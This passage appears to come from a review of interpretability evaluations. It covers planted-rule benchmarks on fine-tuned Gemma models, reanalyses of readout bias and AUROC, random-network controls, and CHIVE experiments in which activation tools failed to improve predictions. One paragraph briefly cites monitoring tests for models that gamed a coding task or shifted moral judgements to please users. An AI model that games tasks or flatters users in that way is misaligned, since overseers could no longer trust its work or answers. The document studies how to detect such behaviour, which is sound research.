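where t is about 1.65 for a 90% interval with 240 models. Zhong and colleagues publish only the separate intervals. However, they gave every method the same ten inputs for each model, and their code repository links to the cached predictions, so anyone can compute the paired differences without running a model.

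The published figures already allow part of this correction. Exactly a quarter of the models have rules of each depth, so the gap between easy and hard depths isn't sampling error. If we combine the intervals for the four depths instead of using the overall ones, the approximate results without explanations are:

| Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| RelP − sample-only | 4.7 ± 2.2 |
| Gradient saliency − sample-only | 2.9 ± 2.3 |
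| RelP − tree vote | 2.6 ± 2.0 |
| RelP − gradient saliency | 1.8 ± 2.1 |
| Circuit tracing − sample-only | −1.7 ± 2.6 |

The interval for gradient saliency's lead over the baseline now excludes zero, though narrowly. Full pairing would probably narrow these intervals further, because two rules of the same depth can also differ a lot in difficulty. It wouldn't remove the randomness in GPT-5.1's rule writing, which also affected Claude Code's search. In a check with four models, the same code scored 83.5% in one run and 77.3% in the next, so Claude Code switched to 40 models.

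A 90% interval also misses the true value one time in ten, and Zhong and colleagues made many comparisons. The consistency of the gradient results therefore matters more than any single interval. Both methods came out ahead in all three setups, which use different models. The blog post describes how easy it is to go wrong without such checks. More than once, its author adjusted a prompt until a tool seemed to work on the test examples, then found that the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

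### Short scores and long lists

RelP's output is also much easier to use than that of the other methods. For each car, it gives one score per field, with a note on how to read the scores. The logit lens returns 1,300 tokens for the same car, and GPT-5.1 has to work out which of them, if any, relate to the rule. So part of RelP's advantage might come from its format.

Zhong and colleagues reply that they tried hard to fix this. They tested at least five versions of the sparse-autoencoder readout and repeatedly reworked the format of the circuit graphs. In the two scenarios where they ran every version, the autoencoder readouts scored between 72.3% and 74.5% without explanations, against 74.0% for the baseline. A logit lens that reported a logit for each field's name scored 73.3%. The main table shows the best version from each family, which if anything favours the tools that failed.

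They also reduced the logit-lens and autoencoder readouts to one score per field and found that these scores barely distinguished the rule's fields from the others. This largely answers the objection for those two tools, but not for circuit tracing, which they left out of that analysis and whose graphs they shortened before giving them to GPT-5.1.

Another complaint is that the tools weren't adapted to the fine-tuned models. Zhong and colleagues cite cost, and they worried that training an autoencoder on car descriptions would leak information about more of the model's answers than the other predictors had. They add that earlier studies also applied a base model's tools to its fine-tuned versions. These are reasonable grounds, but an adapted autoencoder might still do better.

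The planted rules also suit gradients, because each field has its own words in the prompt. If a model flattered users who seemed insecure, no particular word would stand for insecurity, so there would be no obvious set of tokens to sum over. The test uses only one small model. For future work, Zhong and colleagues list larger models and rules about features that the input doesn't name.

### Retraining the same rules

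The October 2026 study by Wang and colleagues is the closest to a replication so far. They planted the same rules again in 80 of the car models with no explanation training, this time using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The retrained models kept more of the original Gemma's general ability. Wang and colleagues then ran nine of the predictors five times on both versions. They don't report each method's average accuracy, so we can't tell from their study whether the ranking holds.

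It offers some indirect support. Among rules of the same depth, the sample-only predictor did much better on those that a single field could nearly reproduce, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The correlation was almost the same for the logit lens, sparse autoencoders, cosine similarity and circuit tracing (0.72 to 0.78), but lower for RelP (0.59) and gradient saliency (0.61). We would expect this pattern if gradients helped with the harder rules and the predictor still had to rely on the ten answers when given the other readouts.

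The study gives less support to the verdict on the logit lens. The logit lens tended to become more useful where retraining restored more of a model's general ability. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a rule of depth 3 in which the brand alone predicts about 85% of the answers. With readouts from the original model, GPT-5.1 wrote a rule based only on price in four runs out of five, and average accuracy was 56%. With readouts from the retrained model, it included the brand in four runs out of five, and average accuracy rose to 76%. Across the six rejected BMWs among the ten examples, brand names appeared among a layer's ten highest-scoring tokens 13 times before retraining and 64 times after.

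The result suggests that the near-zero uplift for the logit lens depends partly on how the rules were planted, much as Szablewski and colleagues found for models with planted habits. But one model chosen as an illustration can't show that the logit lens works in general, and Wang and colleagues stress that their evidence is correlational. General ability may also not be the right explanation. In Zhong and colleagues' tests, the logit lens had its largest uplift on the models trained with web text, yet the three such models Wang and colleagues examined had lost more than a third of their score on general conversation.

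## Finding out why a readout fails

A readout that doesn't improve predictions may lack information about the rule, or it may contain the information in a form that the predictor can't use. The tool needs a redesign if the information is missing, but reprocessing the readout might be enough if the information is there. To tell these cases apart, Zhong and colleagues turn each readout into numbers and check, without using the predictor, whether those numbers depend on the planted rule.

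### Splitting up the variance

Zhong and colleagues first give every field of every car a single score. For gradient saliency and RelP, the score is the field total that the predictor also receives. For the logit lens, it is the average logit of the word that names the field, such as "brand". For sparse autoencoders, it is the sum of the activations of the features whose labels mention the field. They score the five two-valued fields on ten cars for each of the 80 car models with no explanation training, which makes 4,000 scores per method.

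The second step is to find out what makes some scores higher than others. R² measures how much of the variation in the scores a set of predictions accounts for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the overall average)

It is 0 if the predictions do no better than the overall average and 1 if they are exact. The analysis adds information in three stages:

1. Predict each score from the field alone, using the average score for brand, for colour and so on.
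2. Add the field's value, such as BMW or Toyota, and note how much R² rises.
3. Add whether the model's rule uses the field, and note the further rise.

If a readout helps a predictor find the rule, R² should rise a lot at the last stage. A large R² at the first stage indicates a shared bias, meaning a part of the readout that stays the same whether or not the model uses the field. The order of the stages should hardly affect the results, because the planted rules use fields picked at random.

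A readout can be informative even if R² rises only slightly at the last stage. Suppose a tool gives price a score of 10 in a model that ignores it and 12 in a model that uses it, and gives colour scores of 2 and 4. The overall average is 7, and the squared distances from it add up to 68. Predicting from the field averages, 11 and 3, leaves four errors of 1, so R² is 1 − 4/68 = 0.94. Adding whether the model uses the field raises R² by only 0.06, even though the tool separates used from unused fields perfectly once we know what is normal for each field. It therefore helps to divide the last rise by the share of the variation that the first two stages left unexplained, which gives 100% here.

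The last column below makes that division for the figures that Zhong and colleagues publish.

| Readout | Which field | Its value | Whether the rule uses it | Rule's share of what was left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | +0.019 | +0.555 | 59% |
| Gradient saliency | 0.053 | +0.020 | +0.190 | 20% |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | +0.002 | +0.023 | 4% |
| SAE, raw activation | 0.102 | +0.007 | +0.021 | 2% |
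| SAE, TF-IDF | 0.329 | +0.018 | +0.002 | 0.3% |
| SAE, gradient weighting | 0.005 | +0.000 | +0.001 | 0.1% |

More than half the variation in RelP's scores depends on whether the rule uses the field. Nearly half the variation in the logit lens scores, and a third in the TF-IDF scores, depends on which field is being scored. *Pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* reports that the output of these two methods is much the same whatever rule the model learned. But this shared bias can't be the whole explanation, because even after we set it aside, the rule accounts for only 4% of the remaining variation in the logit lens scores and almost none in the autoencoder scores.

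### Comparing a field with itself

Average scores for individual fields show how a shared bias misleads a predictor. Zhong and colleagues publish these scores for all ten fields, including the numeric ones. Each table cell gives the field's average score, first for models whose rule doesn't use the field, then for models whose rule does.

| Field | Logit lens | Gradient saliency | RelP | SAE labels that mention it (TF-IDF) |
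|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | −1.7 → −0.9 | 45.6 → 211.0 | 7.3 → 15.7 | 19.1 → 23.0 |
| Condition | −4.0 → −3.3 | 14.8 → 34.5 | 2.5 → 9.0 | 110.2 → 123.2 |
| Colour | −4.2 → −3.7 | 8.4 → 25.8 | 1.8 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Brand | −9.9 → −9.5 | 14.7 → 41.9 | 3.0 → 10.2 | 4.6 → 4.9 |
| Fuel economy | −10.2 → −9.9 | 20.1 → 175.9 | 3.4 → 18.1 | 17.3 → 18.1 |

When a model's rule uses brand and ignores condition, the logit lens gives condition −4.0 and brand −9.5 on average, so ranking fields by score puts condition above brand. By these averages, the logit lens ranks price first for every possible rule. Even an unused price, at −1.7, scores above any other field that the rule uses.

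Gradient saliency has the same fault, but milder. Price averages 45.6 when it is unused and colour averages 25.8 when it is used, so ranking fields by score would again pick the wrong one. The variance analysis understates this problem because it covers only the five two-valued fields, and among those, every average for a used field is higher than every average for an unused one.

RelP largely avoids the fault. Its lowest average score for a field the rule uses is 7.7, for the number of seats, and its highest for a field the rule doesn't use is 7.3, for price. The margin is so narrow that the order can easily reverse for a single car. Zhong and colleagues write that RelP scores are three to five times higher when the rule uses a field, but their averages give ratios from 1.6 for year to 5.6 for colour.

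One fix is to subtract each field's average score when it is unused. This moves the unused condition from −4.0 to 0 and the used brand from −9.5 to +0.4, which puts them in the right order. The fix works for averages but not for individual cars. The published figures imply that logit-lens scores within a field typically vary by about 2.7 logits from one car or model to another, while used and unused fields never differ by more than 0.7.

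A more direct check compares scores only within each field. For brand, Zhong and colleagues take the scores from models whose rule uses the brand and from models whose rule doesn't, and calculate the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen score from the first group is higher than a randomly chosen one from the second. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Subtracting a constant from all of a field's scores can't change the AUROC, so the AUROC already shows how well the repaired readout would do.

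| Readout | Lowest field | Highest field | Average of ten fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.81 (year) | 0.98 (colour, condition) | 0.90 |
| Gradient saliency | 0.79 (year) | 0.93 (colour) | 0.85 |
| Logit lens | 0.22 (colour) | 0.65 (horsepower) | 0.50 |
| SAE, TF-IDF | 0.49 (interior) | 0.54 (seats, price) | 0.51 |
| SAE, raw activation | 0.48 (condition) | 0.57 (colour) | 0.51 |
| SAE, gradient weighting | 0.50 (most fields) | 0.51 (seats, condition) | 0.50 |

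So subtracting averages could help gradient saliency, which separates used from unused fields well when each field is judged by its own standard. It would do little for the logit lens or the autoencoders, because their scores contain hardly any information about the rule, with or without the bias.

The logit lens's AUROC of 0.22 for colour is odd, because colour's average score is higher when the rule uses it (−3.7 against −4.2). A few extreme scores could produce both results. Suppose colour always scores −4.2 in models that ignore it, while in models that use it, four scores in five are −4.4 and the fifth is −0.9. The second group then averages −3.7, but only one in five of its scores is above −4.2, so the AUROC is 0.2. Zhong and colleagues attribute the result to a bias towards certain tokens from pretraining, but that can't be right as it stands, because a bias that is the same in all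 80 models would raise both groups' scores equally and leave the AUROC at 0.5.

Another weakness of the AUROC is that it compares scores from different models. If one fine-tuned model has slightly higher logits for all words than another, its field names all score higher, regardless of its rule. Training doesn't prevent such shifts, because they don't affect the model's output. Someone repeating the analysis should therefore subtract each car's average over the ten field names as well as each field's average over the models. Until someone tries this, the AUROC of 0.50 is good evidence, but not proof, that the logit lens lacks the information.

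### Counting models instead of scores

Ten scores for brand from the same model aren't ten independent pieces of evidence, because they come from the same weights and the same rule. This affects how far an AUROC must be from 0.5 before we should believe it. For a useless readout, the standard error is

√( (m + n + 1) / (12 × m × n) )

where m and n are the numbers of independent scores in the two groups. Any one field appears in the rules of about 20 of the 80 models. If we count every car separately, m is 200 and n is 600, and the standard error is 0.024. If we count models, m is 20 and n is 60, and it is 0.075.

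The right standard error lies between the two, depending on how similar a model's ten scores are. Zhong and colleagues mark logit-lens results of 0.44 and 0.60 as statistically significant, which is justified only if the scores are nearly independent. With the larger standard error, both results are within the range expected by chance. RelP's score in its weakest field, 0.81, is still about four standard errors above 0.5, so the result for gradients doesn't depend on which standard error is used. The safest approach is to average each model's ten scores before comparing models.

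### When the score leaves something out

Reducing a readout to one number per field can also discard useful information. If a model relies on a car's brand, the logit lens might rank "BMW" and "Toyota" highly without ranking the word "brand" any higher. For example, the names of car makers appeared among the top tokens for Wang and colleagues' retrained model, and GPT-5.1 used them, but the AUROC for field names would not have captured this.

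The autoencoder scores depend on labels as well as features. With TF-IDF selection, condition appears in the labels about 110 times per car and colour never appears. The AUROC of 0.50 for colour therefore means that the readout contains no information about colour, rather than false information. The gradient-weighted version has almost no shared bias because a given field appears in its labels only 0.2 to 0.3 times per car, which leaves hardly any score to be biased. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the features don't divide up the gradient well, but the features might divide it up well and have labels that don't name the fields. Comparing the features' activations across models with different rules, without using the labels, would help to show which explanation is right.

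Averages can also hide a clue that is rare but reliable. With raw activations, features with labels about colour have an average total activation of 58.7 when the rule uses colour and 0.9 when it doesn't, but the AUROC is only 0.57. If these features almost never appear in models that ignore colour, an AUROC of 0.57 means they appear for about one car in seven in models that use colour. In that case, a predictor should trust such a feature when it appears and conclude nothing from its absence.

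### Where shared bias comes from

Part of the bias in the logit lens comes from pretraining. Before any fine-tuning on cars, Gemma 2 had learned that some field names are more likely than others to follow a piece of text. Word frequency probably explains why "price" scores higher than "mpg", but it can't be the only cause, because "brand" is also a common word and scores almost as low as "mpg". The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues designed to correct such bias, would probably reduce the differences between fields, but judging by the AUROC results, it probably wouldn't reveal the rule.

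For autoencoders, the bias comes partly from features that are active whenever a field is present, as with the used BMW, and partly from the labels, which describe general text and so cover some car attributes much better than others. The 110 mentions of "condition" probably include other senses of the word, such as conditions in a contract, because keyword matching can't tell them apart.

The bias in gradient saliency seems to come mostly from the number of tokens in a field, which for numbers depends on the digits. These are the average scores for numeric fields that the rule doesn't use:

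| Field | Usual number of digits | Score | Score per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| Fuel economy | 2 | 20.1 | 10.1 |
| Horsepower | 3 | 36.3 | 12.1 |
| Year | 4 | 29.6 | 7.4 |
| Price | 5 | 45.6 | 9.1 |

Dividing each score by the number of digits removes most of the differences, and an unused price then scores well below a used colour. The correction is imperfect, because a year that the rule uses would fall to about 18 per digit, close to the 14.7 of an unused brand. But unlike subtracting field averages, it doesn't require other models for comparison, and an auditor with a single model to examine won't have 79 others with known rules.

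### Suppressor variables

Correlations between inputs cause a different kind of confusion. A suppressor variable is an input that is unrelated to the right answer but helps a model cancel out noise in another input. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) gives the simplest case, with a signal s and a disturbance d:

x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d, so s = x₁ − x₂

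For example, x₁ could be the advertised price of a car, including a delivery fee, and x₂ the fee. To get the price without the fee, a model has to subtract x₂ from x₁, so their weights are 1 and −1. An attribution method then scores the two as equally important, although the fee is unrelated to the price of the car itself.

In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) analyse a model that must distinguish two classes using two inputs. Only the first input depends on the class, but the noise in the two inputs has a correlation of c. If the noise is equally large in both, the best possible classifier gives the second input a weight of −c times the weight of the first. In their example, c = 0.8, so the second input's weight is 80% of the first's in size. Including the second input raises the best achievable accuracy from 84% to 95%, so ordinary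 training will push a model to use it.

For someone predicting the model's output, a high score for the delivery fee is correct, as it was for the weight of the clothes in the scale example. If the tester counted a field as relevant only when it correlates with the answers, the tester's answer key would be wrong. Zhong and colleagues avoid this by changing one field at a time and checking whether the answer changes. Their planted rules also contain no noise for their models to cancel.

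Someone predicting a model's behaviour can still draw the wrong conclusion from a correct attribution score. *Feature salience* (2026) notes that these scores can't distinguish a model that uses an input as a shortcut from one that uses it to remove an unwanted influence. A model that predicts whether offenders will reoffend might include sex only to cancel its effect on the other inputs, but sex would get a high score whether the model used it this way or as a shortcut. Changing inputs together can distinguish the two uses. If someone adds $500 to both a car's fee and its advertised price, a model that subtracts one from the other gives the same answer, while a model that rejects cars with high fees may change its answer.

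Another approach is to remove the correlations from the data before training, which is called whitening. Clark and colleagues tried five forms of it with 16 attribution methods, on small images in which a model had to tell a T from an L against a blurred background. Blurring makes neighbouring pixels correlated, so background pixels can act as suppressors. Three forms of whitening made the attributions nearly as good as they were without blurring, although the benefit varied a lot between methods. But in the two-input problem, where exact calculation is possible, those three still left weight on the suppressor. Only partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the other inputs can't predict, removed that weight, and it was among the least effective forms on the images. Whitening is therefore unreliable even for images, and it is hard to see how to apply it to the words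 of a prompt. Someone designing a prediction test can more easily generate inputs whose fields vary independently.

### Comparing with random networks

If there is no planted rule to compare scores against, a tester can at least check whether the tool gives equally impressive results on a network that can't contain the mechanism in question. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis found brain activity that appeared to track the people's emotions, because the researchers deliberately didn't correct for testing so many parts of the brain.

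The paper proposes running the same interpretability method on many randomised versions of the network. If B is the number of randomised versions, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised versions that score at least as well as the real one) / (B + 1)

With B randomised versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 versions are enough to get below 0.05. The test treats the method as a whole, so it also works for tools whose statistical behaviour nobody has worked out.

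In the first test, probes read the activations of BERT, an older language model, to tell whether a film review is positive. They did far better than guessing on every layer, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. A random network still turns each word into the same vector every time, so its activations still carry information about which words are in the review, and the probe itself can learn that "terrible" suggests a negative one. In a second test, probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.

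The third test had a more positive result. Probes on the small model Pythia-160m predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, and passing them through random layers reduced it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the last layer the difference from the random networks was far larger than chance would explain. So training added some information about geography, but much less than we would conclude from comparing the probes with guessing.

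Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They tested whether each feature's label helped a language model recognise the text that activates the feature. In many cases, especially with the larger models, the labels scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector each time a word appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests that readable labels require only a consistent vector for each word.

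In every layer of the random networks, a typical feature responded to one word or a few. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. A high score for readable labels doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned, but the number of different words that activate it can provide some evidence.

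Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, left the model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder. In one version, they set the features' initial directions at random and kept them from moving far during training. On Gemma 2 and Llama 3, these autoencoders did almost as well as normal ones on the usual measures. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for readable labels, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts such as sentiment from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts by changing features.

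These near-ties are weaker evidence against autoencoders than they seem. The limit allowed a direction's cosine similarity with its random starting point to fall to 0.8, so the direction could still have a similarity of 0.6 with something it learned. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the autoencoder accounted for 58% of the variance in activations, compared with 85% for a normal one, and edited facts less well. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had label scores above 0.7. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures, not of autoencoders in general.

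Their test on artificial data is more worrying for anyone using features to find a rule. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on them. All four accounted for 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder trained on general text could likewise miss a feature that matters mainly for a rule about cars, and we couldn't tell from its reconstruction score.

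*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* finds that the details of the scoring procedure account for most of the variation in label scores, and that the average score can stay stable while the scores of individual features change a lot. If two papers' scores differ by a few hundredths, the difference may therefore come from the scoring procedure rather than the autoencoders.

### Choosing the control for a prediction test

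A completely random network is a weak control for a readout on planted rules. A logit lens on any trained model will look different from one on a random network, simply because the trained model has learned English. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends stating which alternative explanation a control is meant to exclude. For the car models, the options would include:

| Control | Alternative explanation it tests |
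|---|---|
| Gemma 2 with all weights random | The result needs only the words of the prompt |
| Random layers with the original embeddings | The result was already in the embeddings |
| Gemma 2 before fine-tuning | The result comes from pretraining |
| A car model with a different rule | The result comes from fine-tuning on cars in general |
| The same scores with the "used" and "unused" labels shuffled | The result is a coincidence |

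The original Gemma 2 is probably the most useful of these for an auditor, because it is usually available even when models with other known rules are not. If the logit lens ranks price first both before and after fine-tuning, the high score for price is not evidence about the rule. A difference between the two is worth investigating but does not establish the rule, because narrow fine-tuning also leaves traces of its subject matter in the activations.

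A car model with a different rule is a stricter comparison, because it has the same architecture, the same pretraining and almost the same fine-tuning. The per-field AUROC already makes this kind of comparison. It is good evidence for the gradient methods, which have also failed with random networks. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that, in earlier work on images, saliency maps could still look plausible after researchers had randomised the model's weights.

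Zhong and colleagues didn't give any predictor a readout from the wrong model, but this would be easy to try with their 720 models. A tester could give GPT-5.1 the ten answers from one car model and the RelP scores from another. If accuracy still rose above the sample-only baseline, the gain would have to come from the format or the extra prompting. A fall in accuracy would be harder to interpret, because RelP scores from the wrong model point to the wrong fields and mislead the predictor. The real readout therefore has to produce better predictions than both the wrong model's readout and no readout.

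Controls like these can't show which of several correct-looking explanations is true. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a network that copies its input to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. An explanation that mentions only A predicts every output correctly, and so does one that mentions only B. To find out that both parts matter, someone has to set each one to 1 in turn while the input is 0 and see that the output changes. Either explanation is enough to predict the network's answers, but removing the behaviour requires knowing about both parts, because disabling A alone would change nothing.

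## Testing on behaviour that nobody planted

Researchers know the right answer when they plant a rule in a model, but results on planted rules may not carry over to behaviour that a model picked up in ordinary training. Karvonen and colleagues therefore studied unplanted behaviour and ran experiments to find its causes. In their method, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), language models do nearly all the work of finding odd responses, suggesting causes and testing those causes by editing the prompt. The investigating models cost about $2 in fees per behaviour.

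### From an odd response to a true or false claim

The main test started from 4,714 prompts. More than 90% of them came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and the rest involved tool use or a developer's instructions. The target model answered each prompt 30 times, with some randomness so that the responses differed.

Claude Opus 4.6 reads the 30 responses and rates how unexpected they are. When it flags a behaviour, it writes a yes-or-no question that a reader could answer from any single response. When Gemma 3 misread the function randomNum, for example, the question was roughly whether the response put the top of the function's range at or near "max". Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answers the question for every response. The share of "yes" answers is the behaviour's rate, which was 87% for the randomNum mistake. CHIVE ignores behaviours with a rate below 30%.

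An investigating agent then edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures the rate again with the same question. It does this ten to fifteen times for each behaviour. For randomNum, the results included these:

| Edit | Approximate rate of the mistake |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
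| Add a comment explaining what each input does | 73% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |

The mistake depends on a pair of names that suggest an upper and a lower limit. The rest of the script doesn't affect it, and even a comment with the correct explanation hardly helps.

To turn such results into test items, Opus 4.8 selects up to two edits that changed the behaviour and up to two that didn't. Sonnet 4.6 describes each edit without being given its result. Each claim is that the edit would change the rate by at least 30 percentage points. The thresholds are 50 points for true claims and 15 for false ones, so renaming both inputs gives a true claim and adding the comment gives a false one. Asking for bugs gives neither, because it lowered the rate by 44 points, which is between the thresholds. The false claims aren't easy to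 spot, because each one describes an edit that the investigating agent considered worth testing.

The gap between the 15-point and 50-point thresholds reduces labelling errors due to chance. With 30 responses on each side, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so an edit with no effect will almost never appear to change the rate by 50. Errors are more likely at the lower threshold, because an edit that really changes the rate by 30 points would appear to change it by 15 or less about one time in ten. Karvonen and colleagues had an agent repeat each experiment and kept only the claims it could reproduce, about 90% of them, which should remove most such errors.

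They also dropped claims with a vague cause and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma-3-27B, 1,408 investigations produced 4,433 claims, of which 1,294 remained (682 true and 612 false).

### Three tools and no uplift

The predictor judges each claim either from the transcript alone or with calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table gives its AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

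| Predictor sees | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

In all nine comparisons, the score was lower than the transcript-only baseline. Most of the differences are small enough to be chance, but Gemini did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, losing nearly half of its advantage over guessing. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were barely affected by the same tool, so the harm depends on which model uses the tool as well as on the tool itself. A single AUROC of about 0.81 on this many claims has a standard error of roughly 0.012, so the test could have missed an improvement of about 0.01, but probably not one large enough to matter to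 an auditor.

Karvonen and colleagues tried several ways to make the tools work. They allowed two, five or ten calls per claim, and 16, 32 or 64 tokens per call. With Opus 4.8, the uplift ranged from −0.012 to +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. For conversations under 800 tokens, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's description of every token at once, in case it had been choosing the wrong tokens. They also ran Claude Fable 5 overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool. None of these changes produced any uplift, nor did restoring the claims that the filters had removed or switching the target model to Qwen3-8B.

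When Qwen3-8B reasoned in writing before answering, the transcript-only baseline rose to 0.87, probably because the reasoning gave useful clues. But the reasoning could also be misleading. In one case, the model had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb* and cited the show's popularity, but the show was also first in the list. Moving it to the end reduced how often the model chose it from 30 of 30 responses to 4. A tool that reported unusual attention to list position would have helped here. Yet across the whole set, no tool improved on the transcript-only baseline, even on the 933 claims where the baseline predictor was unsure.

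*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result for activation oracles on five tests of whether a model had misbehaved, for example by gaming a coding task or changing its moral judgement to please a user. The oracle's average AUROC was 0.796, compared with 0.828 for a model that read only the transcript. The transcript reader was a more capable model than the oracle, so this comparison is less controlled than CHIVE's, which uses the same predictor with and without the tool.

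### Why the outputs didn't help

With the tools, the predictor, Opus 4.8, changed its answer on 8% to 16% of claims, depending on the tool and on whether the claim was true. Most of these changes were to "this edit will have no effect". With the natural-language autoencoder, more than four in five were. Accuracy on false claims rose from 74% to 81%, but accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%, so overall accuracy fell by about two points.

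The AUROC hardly changed, as would be expected from a uniform shift towards "no effect". The descriptions therefore seem to have made Opus 4.8 predict "no effect" more readily without making it better at identifying which edits matter.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for the reason in the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions, using language models as judges. The causal link appeared for only 3 of 479 true claims (0.6%). Searching the descriptions of every token in each conversation raised the share to only 1.2%, so poor choice of tokens doesn't explain the low figure. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. The frequency of these clues alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60, while the transcript-only predictor scored 0.77 on the same claims. Combining the two raised the score by only 0.001, so the clues added almost nothing to Opus 4.8's predictions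 from the conversation alone.

Two cases show how the descriptions affected Opus 4.8's judgement. In one, a user asked Gemma for a small model to build a chatbot, and Gemma recommended MiniLM, which can't generate text. Opus 4.8 had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change this recommendation if the prompt included a reminder that the chatbot must answer in natural language. From the transcript alone, it estimated 0.50. It then read the descriptions, none of which mentioned the difference between models that generate text and models that don't. It inferred that the reminder would have nothing to act on and lowered its estimate to 0.25, which was the right direction because the reminder did not change the recommendation.

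In the other case, a user asked what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video platform, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only once, as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and Gemma had copied it from there. With only the transcript, Opus 4.8 identified this source and gave a probability of 0.56 that changing the default would change the behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned generating examples of famous streamers. Because xqc is one, Opus 4.8 wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen the name from memory and lowered its estimate to 0.32.

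Both estimates moved towards "no effect". A tool that moved every estimate in that direction would also have got MiniLM right, so this success is weaker evidence for the tool than it looks.

### Whether descriptions add anything to the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) had already questioned whether verbal descriptions of activations contain more information than the input does. The paper examined two methods that use one language model, the verbaliser, to describe another model's activations. Patchscopes inserts an activation into the verbaliser while it processes a prompt, without any special training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), a close relative of activation oracles, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations.

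Researchers had tested both methods on questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues put the same questions to a model that was given the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this text-only baseline answered 64% correctly on average, as did LIT, while Patchscopes answered 38% correctly. With Ministral 8B, the scores were 68% for the baseline, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. A good score on these questions therefore can't show that a method reveals anything about the target model.

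A better test needs facts that only the target model has been trained on. Li and colleagues trained a target model on biographies of invented people, including their tastes and home countries, then asked the verbaliser about them. Both methods scored zero. When only the verbaliser had been trained on a set of invented facts, LIT answered between 12% and 45% of the questions correctly, depending on the attribute. Its scores were no better on average when both models had been trained on the facts. The verbaliser was apparently recognising the name and answering from its own training rather than from the target model's activations.

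These experiments used small models and older methods, so their results may not apply to newer tools. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a case where descriptions of a model's activations do help. They asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's author. They worded the questions in 32 ways, and for almost every wording Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when given the text itself. The activations evidently contained information about the writers that was missing from Qwen's answers when it was asked directly.

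However, Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so how much a description adds depends on the model reading it. This may partly explain CHIVE's result, since its predictors are far more capable than its target models and can infer a lot from a transcript. An auditor examining the most capable model available would have no stronger model to use as a predictor, so the transcript-only baseline might be easier to beat.

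Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that when a transcript settles whether a statement is true, a description of the model's activations can't contain more information about the statement's truth than the transcript does. In Denamganaï's tests, the descriptions contained much less. Denamganaï wrote a true account of each of about 95 conversations, along with false versions that changed one or two details, and had a language model rank them using either the transcript or a natural-language autoencoder's description of the activations. On a scale where 0% is the score with mismatched evidence and 100% is a perfect ranking, rankings based on the transcript scored 92% to 100%. Those based on the descriptions scored 12% for one target model and about 25% for another.

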